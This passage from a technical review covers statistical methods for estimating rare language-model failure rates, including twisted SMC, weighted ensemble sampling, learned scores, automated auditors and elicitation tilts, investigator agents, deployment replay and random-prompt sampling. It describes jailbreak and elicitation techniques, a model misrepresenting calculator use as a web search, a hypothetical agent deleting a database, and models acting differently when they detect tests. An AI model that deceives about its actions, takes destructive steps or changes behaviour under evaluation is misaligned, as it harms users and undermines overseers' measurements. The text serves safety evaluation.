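3. Draw $N$ partial responses from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to their weights. Promising ones are likely to appear several times and others to disappear.
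4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then multiply the average weights from all the steps:

$$\hat\mu = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_t^{(k)}.$$

If a response is never copied, each twist appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the twists cancel and leave the ordinary importance weight times $f(y)$. Copying doesn't change the estimate's expected value, because the estimate includes the average weight at every step. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any twist that is positive wherever failure is still possible.

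Suppose there are four partial responses, the original model is the proposal, and the tester applies the twist only once, halfway through. Three score 0.001 and the fourth scores 0.1, so the average weight is 0.02575. Each new draw has a 97% probability of picking the fourth. If all four draws pick it and one of the four continuations fails, that continuation's final weight is $1/0.1 = 10$ and the others' are zero, for an average of 2.5. The estimate is $0.02575 \times 2.5 \approx 0.064$, close to the 1/16 you would expect if a quarter of the partial responses are risky and a quarter of those fail. Multiplying all four scores by ten would not change the estimate, because the factor cancels.

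The best proposal for a given twist picks each token with probability proportional to $p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$. With the ideal twist, the first weight is then $\mu$ and all later weights are 1, so every run gives $\mu$ exactly. But the ideal twist before the first token is $\mu$ itself, the quantity being estimated. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly for a ten-token response from GPT-2 could mean summing over about $10^{47}$ sequences.

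In practice the twist is a learned approximation. *Foresight* (2026), which applies the method to rare events in random processes, trains a classifier to approximate it. The classifier can estimate the probability of the rare event directly, but that estimate has no error bar and is biased if the classifier is miscalibrated. Using the classifier as a twist solves both problems, since a bad twist makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

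Twisted SMC can also be used to check the samples. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of $\mu$ is too low on average, so its average is a lower bound on $\ln\mu$. Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound that requires an exact draw from the failure posterior. The sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences is at most the gap between these bounds, so the gap can reveal that the samples miss a kind of failure. For a very rare failure, though, the tester would first have to find an example by naive sampling.

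### Learning a twist without examples

Learning the twist is difficult for the same reason. A yes-or-no judge doesn't measure partial progress, and Yang and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues' training method needs examples of the failure. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* reports the same difficulty when the target outputs are unlikely under the original model. Its solution is self-distillation, which repeatedly trains the model on its own guided outputs until the target is less unusual. Anyone using this to estimate a failure rate would still have to compute the weights with the original model's probabilities.

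A tester can also work up to a rare failure through milder events, by learning a twist for an event common enough to observe, using it to generate examples of a rarer one, and repeating. Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, which Zixuan Liu and three colleagues proposed in August 2026, combines twists with levels of increasing rarity. All four later helped develop weighted ensemble sampling for text, but they compared the new method only with standard twisted SMC, so their results don't show how much the levels help. The levels also require a graded score, because a tester can't use yes-or-no judgments to define a milder version of the failure.

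Yang and colleagues tried a twist that needs no training. They sampled 20 two-token continuations of each partial response and averaged the target token's log probability across them. On ten single-token events with rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. Repeated copying had filled the population with descendants of a few high-scoring partial responses. Because the twist was simple and hand-made, the result is weak evidence of how a well-trained one would perform.

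### Weighted ensemble sampling

Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026. The original model generates every token, so there is no proposal to learn. At regular checkpoints, the program sorts the partial responses into bins by a score. It then resamples each occupied bin to about the same number of responses, drawing from the bin's current members in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the draws.

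Suppose there are eight partial responses, each with weight 1/8. At a checkpoint, seven look ordinary and go in one bin, while one looks suspicious and goes in another. Each bin gets four places.

| Bin | Before | After | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 responses of weight 0.125 | 4 responses of weight 0.21875 (a merge) | 0.875 |
| Suspicious | 1 response of weight 0.125 | 4 copies of weight 0.03125 (a split) | 0.125 |

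The model then continues all eight. The four copies soon diverge because the model picks its tokens at random. If two of them end in failure and no ordinary response does, the estimate is $2 \times 0.03125 = 0.0625$. If an ordinary response also fails, it adds 0.21875 to the estimate, seven times as much as each failed copy. The large weights on unexpected failures keep the estimate unbiased but make it noisy.

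Weights can shrink at every checkpoint, so the method can give estimates far smaller than one divided by the number of responses. In one run that Liu and colleagues trace, a small model writes a children's story, and a toxicity score of at least 7 counts as a failure. A story about a stubborn donkey scores −1.19 after four tokens, −4.13 after eight and 0.68 after twelve. It reaches 6.33 when the donkey wants to put its head out of a hole. The program splits the story there, and the two endings score 9.29 and 8.28. In one ending the donkey kicks something, which few readers would call toxic, so the estimated rate is a better measure of how often the classifier gives a score of at least 7 than of how often the model writes a toxic story.

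The estimate is unbiased however the tester defines the bins. Their quality determines the variance, which for a large number $N$ of partial responses is approximately $\sigma^2/N$, with

$$\sigma^2 = U_0 + \sum_{\text{bins } j} \frac{m_j^2}{a_j}\,(V_j + U_j).$$

The sum runs over all the bins at all the checkpoints. $m_j$ is the probability that an ordinary response falls in bin $j$ at that bin's checkpoint, and $a_j$ is the share of places the bin receives. $V$ measures how much the chance of eventual failure varies among the bin's members, and $U$ measures how much that chance typically changes before the next checkpoint. $U_0$ is the same quantity at the start. Weighted ensemble sampling beats naive sampling only if $\sigma^2$ is below $\mu(1-\mu)$, so with a poor score it can do worse.

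### Comparison and choice of layer

The judge's score is not very informative for a response of four tokens, so Liu and colleagues first sort responses by the model's hidden representations (its internal activations). They compress these to 32 dimensions and group them into 12 clusters. The clusters aren't labelled as risky or safe, so this step only stops common beginnings from crowding out unusual ones. After eight tokens, the program switches to bins based on the judge's score, with narrower bins for higher scores.

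They tested this on a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that wrote stories of 20 tokens each. For one prompt, about a girl who finds a cabinet, the failure rate was $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ across roughly a million stories sampled in the ordinary way. Each method was limited to 14,336 stories, of which twisted SMC and the steered proposal from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 10,240 for training.

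| Method | Mean estimate ($10^{-5}$) | Standard deviation between runs ($10^{-5}$) | Estimates of zero | Efficiency relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling (expected) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Steered proposal | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
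| Weighted ensemble, layer 3, last token | 1.19 | 2.9 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted ensemble, layers 3 and 4, last token | 1.25 | 2.1 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 4, average of all tokens | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Liu and colleagues report the last column's figure only for weighted ensemble sampling. The other two figures in that column come from the same calculation, which divides the variance of naive sampling by the variance between runs.

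They emphasise that the mean estimates are close to the naive benchmark, with an error of 1.0% for the best weighted ensemble and 10.5% for twisted SMC. But the benchmark contains only about 13 failures, so its own relative error is about 28%, and the means over 40 runs are no more precise. The spread between runs is a better guide. By that measure, the best versions of weighted ensemble sampling were about twice as efficient as naive sampling, while twisted SMC and steering were less efficient. If training is left out, twisted SMC and steering were 1.6 and 2.2 times as efficient as naive sampling, so a tester who can reuse a proposal might still prefer them.

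Depending on the choice of layer, the gain ranged from none to twofold. Averaging the last layer over all the tokens was the most reliable option, though no choice was best for all four prompts. With only 40 runs and scattered results, the difference between 2.02 and 2.16 isn't meaningful, but random bins did badly on every prompt, with efficiencies of 0.15 to 0.33.

The effective sample sizes in this experiment are misleading. For the layer 4 version, the hits had an effective sample size of 752, which would normally mean an error of about 4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 155% of the mean. The formula assumes the hits are independent, but most were copies descended from a few common ancestors. Repeating the whole run is a much safer way to estimate the error.

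Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the last layer's average because it had done well on the stories. With 1,024 responses per run and five runs per request, the mean estimates were closer to the benchmark than those of twisted SMC and steering in all six categories of harm, on both models. However, some of these failures weren't rare. For the three Llama requests in the main results, the standard deviations were:

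| Request category | Failure rate | Weighted ensemble | Naive sampling (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Weighted ensemble sampling had a clear advantage over naive sampling only on the rarest of the three, and five runs are too few to measure that advantage well. The test also put the methods that need training at a disadvantage, because they had 768 responses to learn from, which would include about two failures at a rate of 0.25%.

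A stronger argument for weighted ensemble sampling is that the tester can change the definition of failure after sampling. For a story about a rhinoceros, Liu and colleagues set the toxicity threshold at 5, then reused the same samples with a threshold of 3, which outputs meet about 6.6 times as often. Weighted ensemble estimates based on hidden representations stayed within about 2% of the benchmark. Estimates from twisted SMC and steering were about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on outputs that met the original, narrower definition.

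### Learning the score from embeddings

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-made score of subset simulation with a learned one. They use a model's embeddings (the vectors it uses to represent inputs) to measure how close each case lies to a region of known failures, and they call these measures rulers. The method sets its thresholds from the data, as in ordinary subset simulation. They also prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with high probability even if the tester stops early.

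On misclassified handwritten digits, where naive sampling provided the true rates, the average absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of traditional subset simulation with tuned settings. Traditional subset simulation systematically overestimated the rates.

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to jailbreak prompts like those produced by PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works on another. The rulers used hidden states from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When at least one prompt in 1,000 was adversarial, the best ruler's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so independent estimates would normally differ from them by more than 2.6%. The estimates and reference values therefore probably share some data,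 and the small difference doesn't establish that the true rates are known to within 2.6%.

The ruler also worked on prompts from an attack similar to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with an error of 2.9%, but only after recalibration. Rulers that separated good cases from bad ones more clearly, as measured by KL divergence, tended to give better estimates, so KL divergence offers some guidance for choosing a ruler. A learned score still depends on the failures used to build it, and a kind of failure absent from the embeddings would affect neither the ruler nor its KL divergence.

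### Failures decided by a single token

All these methods assume that some partial responses are visibly closer to failure than others. Suppose an answer becomes harmful in four steps, such as a mildly bad suggestion followed by three increasingly dangerous ones, and each step happens in a tenth of the responses that reached the previous one, so the failure rate is $10^{-4}$. A tester extends 1,000 partial responses and, after each step, keeps those that got worse and copies them until there are 1,000 again. In the ideal case, the relative error is about 19%. Naive sampling with 1,000 complete responses has a relative error of about 316% and will usually find no failures.

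Now suppose the failure depends on one token. A coding agent writes an ordinary plan, and at the next token it starts a command to delete a database with probability $10^{-4}$. Until then, every partial response has the same chance of failing, so even the ideal twist gives them all the same value, and copying one rather than another doesn't help. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 partial responses contains the failure token is about 10%, the same as with naive sampling. Once that token has appeared, splitting only produces more continuations of the same failure.

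Better hidden representations can't solve this, because a model's activations depend only on the text so far and the next token is chosen at random. Identical partial responses therefore have identical activations, even if only one of them goes on to the dangerous token. A proposal that makes that token more likely can help. Twisted SMC can do this if the twist accounts for the consequences of each possible token before the model samples one. Weighted ensemble sampling always samples from the original model, so it can't make the dangerous token more likely.

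This probably contributed to the poor result of Yang and colleagues' hand-made twist. Their events required one particular token, and the method copied promising beginnings without changing the model's token probabilities, so even after a promising beginning the model had to sample a very unlikely token.

Refusals can be similar if a model's first few words determine whether it refuses or complies. In Liu and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, the first checkpoint came after 16 tokens. If a model starts to comply only once in 100,000 tries, 1,024 partial responses have about a 1% chance of including one that complies. In the other 99% of runs, the program would use its whole budget copying refusals.

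A tester can partly check for this by stopping a set of responses at a checkpoint, generating many continuations of each, and comparing the failure rates between responses. If the rates differ widely and the score predicts which are higher, splitting should help. For a very rare failure, the tester would have to use a milder event, which may develop gradually even when the severe one doesn't. The same failure can also develop gradually in some responses and suddenly in others. A staged method may then estimate the gradual route well and give similar answers in almost every run, while missing a sudden route that is more common.

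## Turning red-team prompts into deployment failure rates, 2025 and 2026

Trained proposals and staged sampling estimate how often a model fails on a prompt that the tester has already chosen. A failure rate for deployment also depends on how often users send that prompt. If the tester draws a prompt $x$ from a search $q(x)$ and a response $y$ from a proposal $q(y \mid x)$, a failure has the weight

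$$w(x,y) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The second ratio comes from token probabilities, and it equals 1 if the model writes its response in the normal way. The first ratio requires the probability of the prompt both in ordinary use and under the search, and most red teams know neither.

### Automated auditors

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, tests a model for a behaviour that the tester describes in a sentence. An auditor model works out what the behaviour involves, invents scenarios, plays the user in each one, and scores the transcripts from 0 to 10. Anthropic compared 16 frontier models by their elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

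An elicitation rate is a hit rate, and it would be a failure rate only if the reference distribution were whatever Bloom generates. Converting it to a rate for real users would require $p(x)$, which is unknown. Even $q(x)$ is hard to compute, although the auditor is a language model with token probabilities, because the same message could come from many scenarios and $q(x)$ is the sum over all of them. In another post about audits, Anthropic describes its frequency estimates as a rough ballpark, because Anthropic was searching for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

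Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, made Bloom's search more aggressive. Their auditor revises its strategy after seeing how earlier conversations scored. They also tilt the tested model's next-token distribution towards what the same model would write under instructions to show the behaviour:

$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; p(y_t \mid s, x, \pi, y_{<t})^{\beta}.$$

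Here $s$ is a system prompt that asks for the behaviour, $\pi$ is a short opening phrase that discourages refusals, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. With $\beta = 0$, the model responds normally.

Skapars and Manino tested four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight behaviours, with 100 scenarios each. When they tested whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, the best of several ordinary conversations scored 51% of the maximum on average, while the new method scored 100%. The new method scored higher than ordinary Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. They describe this score as a measure of how readily a behaviour can be elicited, which may differ from how often it occurs.

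That difference can be large. In another experiment, they counted how many ordinary replies the model had to write before the best of them scored as well, on average, as a single tilted reply. The count ranged from 11 to 898 over six combinations, with a median of 48.5. For political bias, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same ordinary scores (28% and 27%), but Qwen needed 63 replies and Gemma 491.

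Skapars and Manino also checked that the tilted replies were plausible. The original model gave their tokens a geometric mean probability of 37%, compared with 27.5% for the best ordinary replies. A high probability per token doesn't make the failure common. At 37% per token, a particular 50-token reply has a probability of about $10^{-22}$, and the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that fail.

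Their tilted distribution could serve as a proposal for importance sampling, because the tester knows both $p$ and $q$ for every token. The program would have to stop blocking tokens that are too unlikely under the original model, since this breaks the coverage condition. It would also have to stop keeping only one of several replies for each scenario, chosen partly for its high score. Removing the block made little difference to the results, so that change would do little harm. However, the high-scoring replies found by ordinary sampling were no more likely under the tilt than earlier ordinary replies. The tilt therefore favours some kinds of failure over others, which would make the weights uneven.

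### A trained investigator and a lower bound

Language models can supply both prompt probabilities. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) treat the search for prompts as a form of Bayesian inference. One language model provides the prior, the probability $p(x)$ of each prompt. The posterior favours prompts that are likely under the prior and also likely to produce the behaviour, so it corresponds to the failure posterior. They train a second model, the investigator, to generate prompts with probabilities $q(x)$ that approximate this posterior. A tester can calculate $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ by multiplying the probabilities each model assigns to the prompt's tokens.

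Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed this approach further in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025). The lab used reinforcement learning to train AI investigators to write realistic prompts for models including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. According to *Transluce*, 3Blue1Brown's profile of the lab, the investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

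Training on a very rare behaviour is difficult because almost every attempt earns a reward of zero. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that the lab got a smoother reward by sampling from a separate proposal model. This reward, which Transluce calls the propensity bound (PRBO), is a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

A bound of this kind follows from Jensen's inequality. Let $f(x,y)$ be the judge's score, between 0 and 1 but never exactly 0, and let $\mu(x)$ be its average over the model's ordinary responses to prompt $x$. Start from the reweighting identity and take logarithms:

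$$\ln \mu(x) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)\, f(x,y)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\bigl[\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln q(y \mid x) + \ln f(x,y)\bigr].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is the reverse KL divergence from the proposal to the failure posterior. The bound therefore tightens as this divergence shrinks, and is exact when the proposal matches the posterior.

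With a yes-or-no judge, a single harmless response would make the right-hand side minus infinity. The tester can avoid this by applying the inequality only to the hits:

$$\mu(x) \;\ge\; r\,\exp\bigl(\text{average of } \ln w \text{ over the hits}\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the hit rate. Using the full weight $w(x,y)$ gives a bound for a whole distribution of prompts instead of a single prompt.

Suppose half the proposal's draws are hits. Half of those hits have a weight of $10^{-5}$ and the rest $10^{-7}$. The ordinary estimate of the failure rate is about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the lower bound is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Suppose the model also has another kind of failure, with a probability of $10^{-4}$, that the proposal never produces. The ordinary estimate is then about 40 times too low, but the lower bound of five failures in ten million still holds. Missed failures can only make the true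 rate higher than the estimate, so a lower bound remains valid despite the error that importance sampling is most prone to.

A bound calculated from a sample also has random error, which the tester can allow for without knowing the spread of the weights. The ordinary estimate $\hat\mu$ is never negative and its average is at most $\mu$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20\mu$ at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on $\mu$ with 95% confidence, provided the tester fixed the proposal before drawing the sample.

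A lower bound is evidence that a model is unsafe, but a low value isn't evidence that it is safe, because the proposal may have been poor. A bound for a single prompt also doesn't measure how many users will send something similar. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later Transluce project, used automated elicitation to catalogue more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour. The size of such a catalogue depends on the search as well as on the models.

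The prompts to which a language model assigns high probability can also differ greatly from what users write. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of queries instead of individual prompts, which makes it easier to connect the search to real traffic. A developer could count how often each category occurs. If a category makes up one conversation in 5,000, and the model fails on 2% of real queries in it, the category contributes $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to the overall failure rate. The 2% has to be measured on queries that resemble the real ones, because a search tends to favour the wording most likely to cause a failure.

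### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid having to model users by replaying real ChatGPT conversations with a new model. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The sample excludes temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from employees, the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The estimates therefore apply to this part of ChatGPT's traffic.

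In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. It fixed the main predictions after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all the categories.

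This is good accuracy for a forecast made before release, but many rates hardly change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. When they removed those differences by comparing simulations with each other, switching from old conversations to current ones changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5.

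They also tried to predict deployment rates from red-team hit rates by regression. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each category, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of three earlier models' hit rates and deployment rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's deployment rate from its hit rate. The table compares some of the results, in cases per 100,000 turns.

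| Category | Measured after release | Replayed conversations | Regression on hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Replaying conversations was more accurate than the regression in six of the nine categories where the two could be compared. The regression failed badly for non-violent wrongdoing because GPT-5.4 never misbehaved on the hard prompts, although it did so about once in 9,000 real turns. Fitting a line through three points is a poor substitute for importance weights because it assumes that the relationship between the failure rates on hard prompts and in real use will stay the same for the next model.

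OpenAI says it uses the Challenging Prompts for system cards and launch decisions. Its GPT-5.5 card gives two harassment rates, one a hit rate on hard conversations and the other from naive sampling, so neither is reweighted.

Naive sampling also limits how rare a failure the method can measure. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but leave this to future work.

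The correction would be fairly simple, because a log gives the missing $p(x)$. If the reference distribution is a log of $N$ conversations, each has probability $1/N$, and the tester chooses the probability $q$ of replaying it. Suppose the log contains 100 million conversations and the new model would fail on 100 of them, a rate of $10^{-6}$. A classifier that needs little compute marks 100,000 conversations as risky, including 90 of the 100 failures. The tester replays 50,000 marked and 50,000 unmarked conversations. The marked conversations produce about 45 failures, each with a weight of 0.002, for an estimate of $9 \times 10^{-7}$. Sampling uniformly from the log with the same number of replays would usually find no failures.

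The estimate is slightly low because the unmarked sample will almost certainly miss the other ten failures. If the classifier had marked only 10 of the 100 failures, the same procedure would usually give about $10^{-7}$, with no sign that this was a tenth of the true rate.

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That increase is modest given that the conversations were collected in 2023 and 2024, but they came from users of OpenAI's own models, so the result may not carry over to other companies.

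Real conversations also look less like tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional test sets. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and reweighting can't correct for this if the tester never samples prompts that look real.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results of tool calls, and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code and records of similar calls. A judge based on GPT-5.4, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra information, the judge chose the simulated transcript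 only 11.6% of the time.

### Prompts built from random numbers

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* instead uses an artificial prompt distribution that anyone can reproduce. The method, RARETRAP (September 2026), comes from researchers at Pennsylvania State University. It needs only a model's text output, so it also works on commercial models.

RARETRAP turns random numbers into prompts with the help of a small "surrogate" model, such as Qwen3-0.6B. Only the surrogate's token embeddings matter, the vectors that represent each token in its vocabulary. The procedure is:

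1. Draw a vector $z$ of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of 40 positions $\ell$ in the prompt, calculate the point

$$e_\ell(z) = m + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell z,$$

where $m$ is the average token embedding and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The matrix $Q$ carries the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and $R_\ell$ rotates them differently for each position.

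3. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the model being tested and score its response.

The program picks $Q$ and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed, so each $z$ always gives the same prompt. The normal distribution of $z$ therefore defines a distribution over prompts, and the tester never has to calculate the probability of an individual prompt.

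Subset simulation, the form of splitting that structural engineers developed, suits this setup because it can make small random changes to $z$. RARETRAP starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 produce failures, it reports that share directly. Otherwise it increases the sample to 1,000 and raises the threshold in stages, keeping the top tenth at each stage.

The researchers measured two failures, both of which waste computing power. One is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, with the score

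$$1 - D_2 D_3 D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the share of $n$-token sequences in the response that are distinct. A score of at least 0.99 counts as a failure.

RARETRAP produced an estimate in all 40 tests on open-weight models. In 16 of them, the failure was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to all 200 prompts. That result would be a very poor forecast for ordinary use, because prompts made of tokens chosen by their position in embedding space need not be meaningful, and reasoning models can produce very long responses to confusing prompts.

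The researchers checked RARETRAP's estimates against naive sampling in four cases, running RARETRAP five times for each. In all four cases, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from naive sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these tests. They also warn that ties between scores, such as when two responses have the same length, can bias the estimates.

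For commercial models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, they estimated the probability of very long responses:

| Model and reasoning effort | Tokens that count as a failure | Estimated probability | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{-2}$ | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3,700 |

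At 20,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's estimate is about 39 times as high as Sonnet's, but the models ran at different effort settings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Sonnet. If Sonnet's estimate counts blocked prompts as short responses, its rate among the prompts it answered was about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$, which reduces the gap to a factor of 11. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget and the user would have received no text.

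The choice of surrogate had a large effect. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a very long response was 0.545 with its own embeddings and 0.0093 with those of Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers report changes of up to two orders of magnitude, though this factor of about 59 is the largest in their results. The surrogate also affected comparisons between models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to produce extreme repetition with one surrogate and 7 times as likely with another.

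Each estimate describes a different distribution of prompts, so these differences don't mean that either is wrong. The researchers say that the results are controlled reference measures and shouldn't be read as estimates of how often failures happen in deployment. A fixed surrogate is still useful for tracking whether a change to a model makes a failure rarer, as long as the failure doesn't just move to prompts the surrogate seldom produces.

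### Users who adapt

A log or a language model can provide a fixed distribution of ordinary users' prompts, but attackers change their prompts in response to the deployed model. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time and appears in one conversation in a billion, so it adds $5 \times 10^{-10}$ to the failure rate. If someone posts it online and its share rises to one in 100,000, it adds $5 \times 10^{-6}$, even though the model hasn't changed. Weights based on traffic from before the post would underestimate the jailbreak's contribution by a factor of ten thousand.

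One solution is to report the two groups separately. If a share $a$ of conversations comes from attackers, the overall rate is

$$\mu = (1-a)\,\mu_{\text{ordinary}} + a\,\mu_{\text{attack}}.$$

Importance sampling can estimate $\mu_{\text{ordinary}}$. The second rate has a definite value only for a specified attacker, with a given method, number of attempts and computing power. For that attacker, an unweighted red-team success rate is sensible to report. The share $a$ is a guess about the future, so a developer would do better to report results for several values of $a$ than to give a single failure rate that assumes one value without stating it.

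An attacker's average success rate may matter less than the best prompt they can find, since they can reuse it. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query address this more closely, although they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. OpenAI also says that adversarial testing remains necessary alongside deployment simulation.

### When the judge fails more often than the model

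If the true failure rate is $10^{-6}$ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, only about one in 101 flagged responses is a real failure. Missing half the real failures would distort the estimate much less, since it would only halve their contribution.

Subtracting the judge's false-positive rate takes a lot of data. The tester would have to know that rate to within 1% of its value just to make the error as small as the true failure rate. Measuring it that precisely takes about 10,000 false positives, and therefore about 100 million responses already known to be harmless. Reducing the error to a tenth of the failure rate would take 100 times as many responses.

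Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem, because its estimate converges to the rate at which the judge flags responses. But it can make the flagged responses few enough to check by hand. In the example with 100 million logged conversations, this judge would wrongly flag about five of the 50,000 marked conversations and five of the unmarked ones. The tester would have to read 55 flagged responses, 45 of them real failures. As in the region-A example, one unnoticed false alarm from the unmarked group would add twenty times the true failure rate to the estimate.

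A search can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. An investigator that gets its reward from the judge is rewarded for harmless text that the judge flags just as it is for real failures. Skapars and Manino used the same judge to select conversations and to score them, and they note that the absolute scores depend on its reliability. They had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the transcripts as well, and the two agreed closely. But agreement on a few hundred transcripts can't establish a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. When they ran each behaviour's judge on transcripts for the other behaviours, most judges gave few high scores, but the one for reinforcing delusions gave too many, probably because its criteria were vague.

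Agreement between OpenAI's forecasts and the rates measured after release doesn't show that either is correct, because Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5-based graders for both. If a grader wrongly flags 50 harmless turns in every 100,000 both times, those errors raise both rates and make them agree more closely.

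## Why the weights mislead when model behaviour is not smooth

A reweighted estimate can be unbiased and still be wrong in most runs. In the region-A example, 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic fell in region A, the model failed on 1% of it, and the tester gave A half of 10,000 draws. Suppose the model also fails on every prompt containing a certain phrase, and these prompts all lie outside A and make up 0.01% of traffic. The true failure rate is now $10^{-5} + 10^{-4} = 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, and ten failures in eleven come from prompts with that phrase.

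The tester doesn't know about the phrase and samples as before. Each of the 5,000 draws outside A has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the pocket, so the expected number of pocket hits is 0.5. With the usual 50 hits from A, the possible results are:

| Hits from the pocket | Probability | Estimated failure rate | Effective sample size of the hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 50 |
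| 1 | 30% | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.1 |
| 2 or more | 9% | $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$ or more | 2.1 or more |

These estimates average out to the true rate, but the most likely one is 11 times too low, with an apparent error of only 14%. A single hit from the pocket has a weight of about 2, which lifts the estimate to nearly twice the true rate.

Effective sample size is higher for the worse of these two estimates. It is 50 when the sample misses the pocket and about 1 when the sample contains one point from the pocket, even though the second estimate is much closer to the truth.

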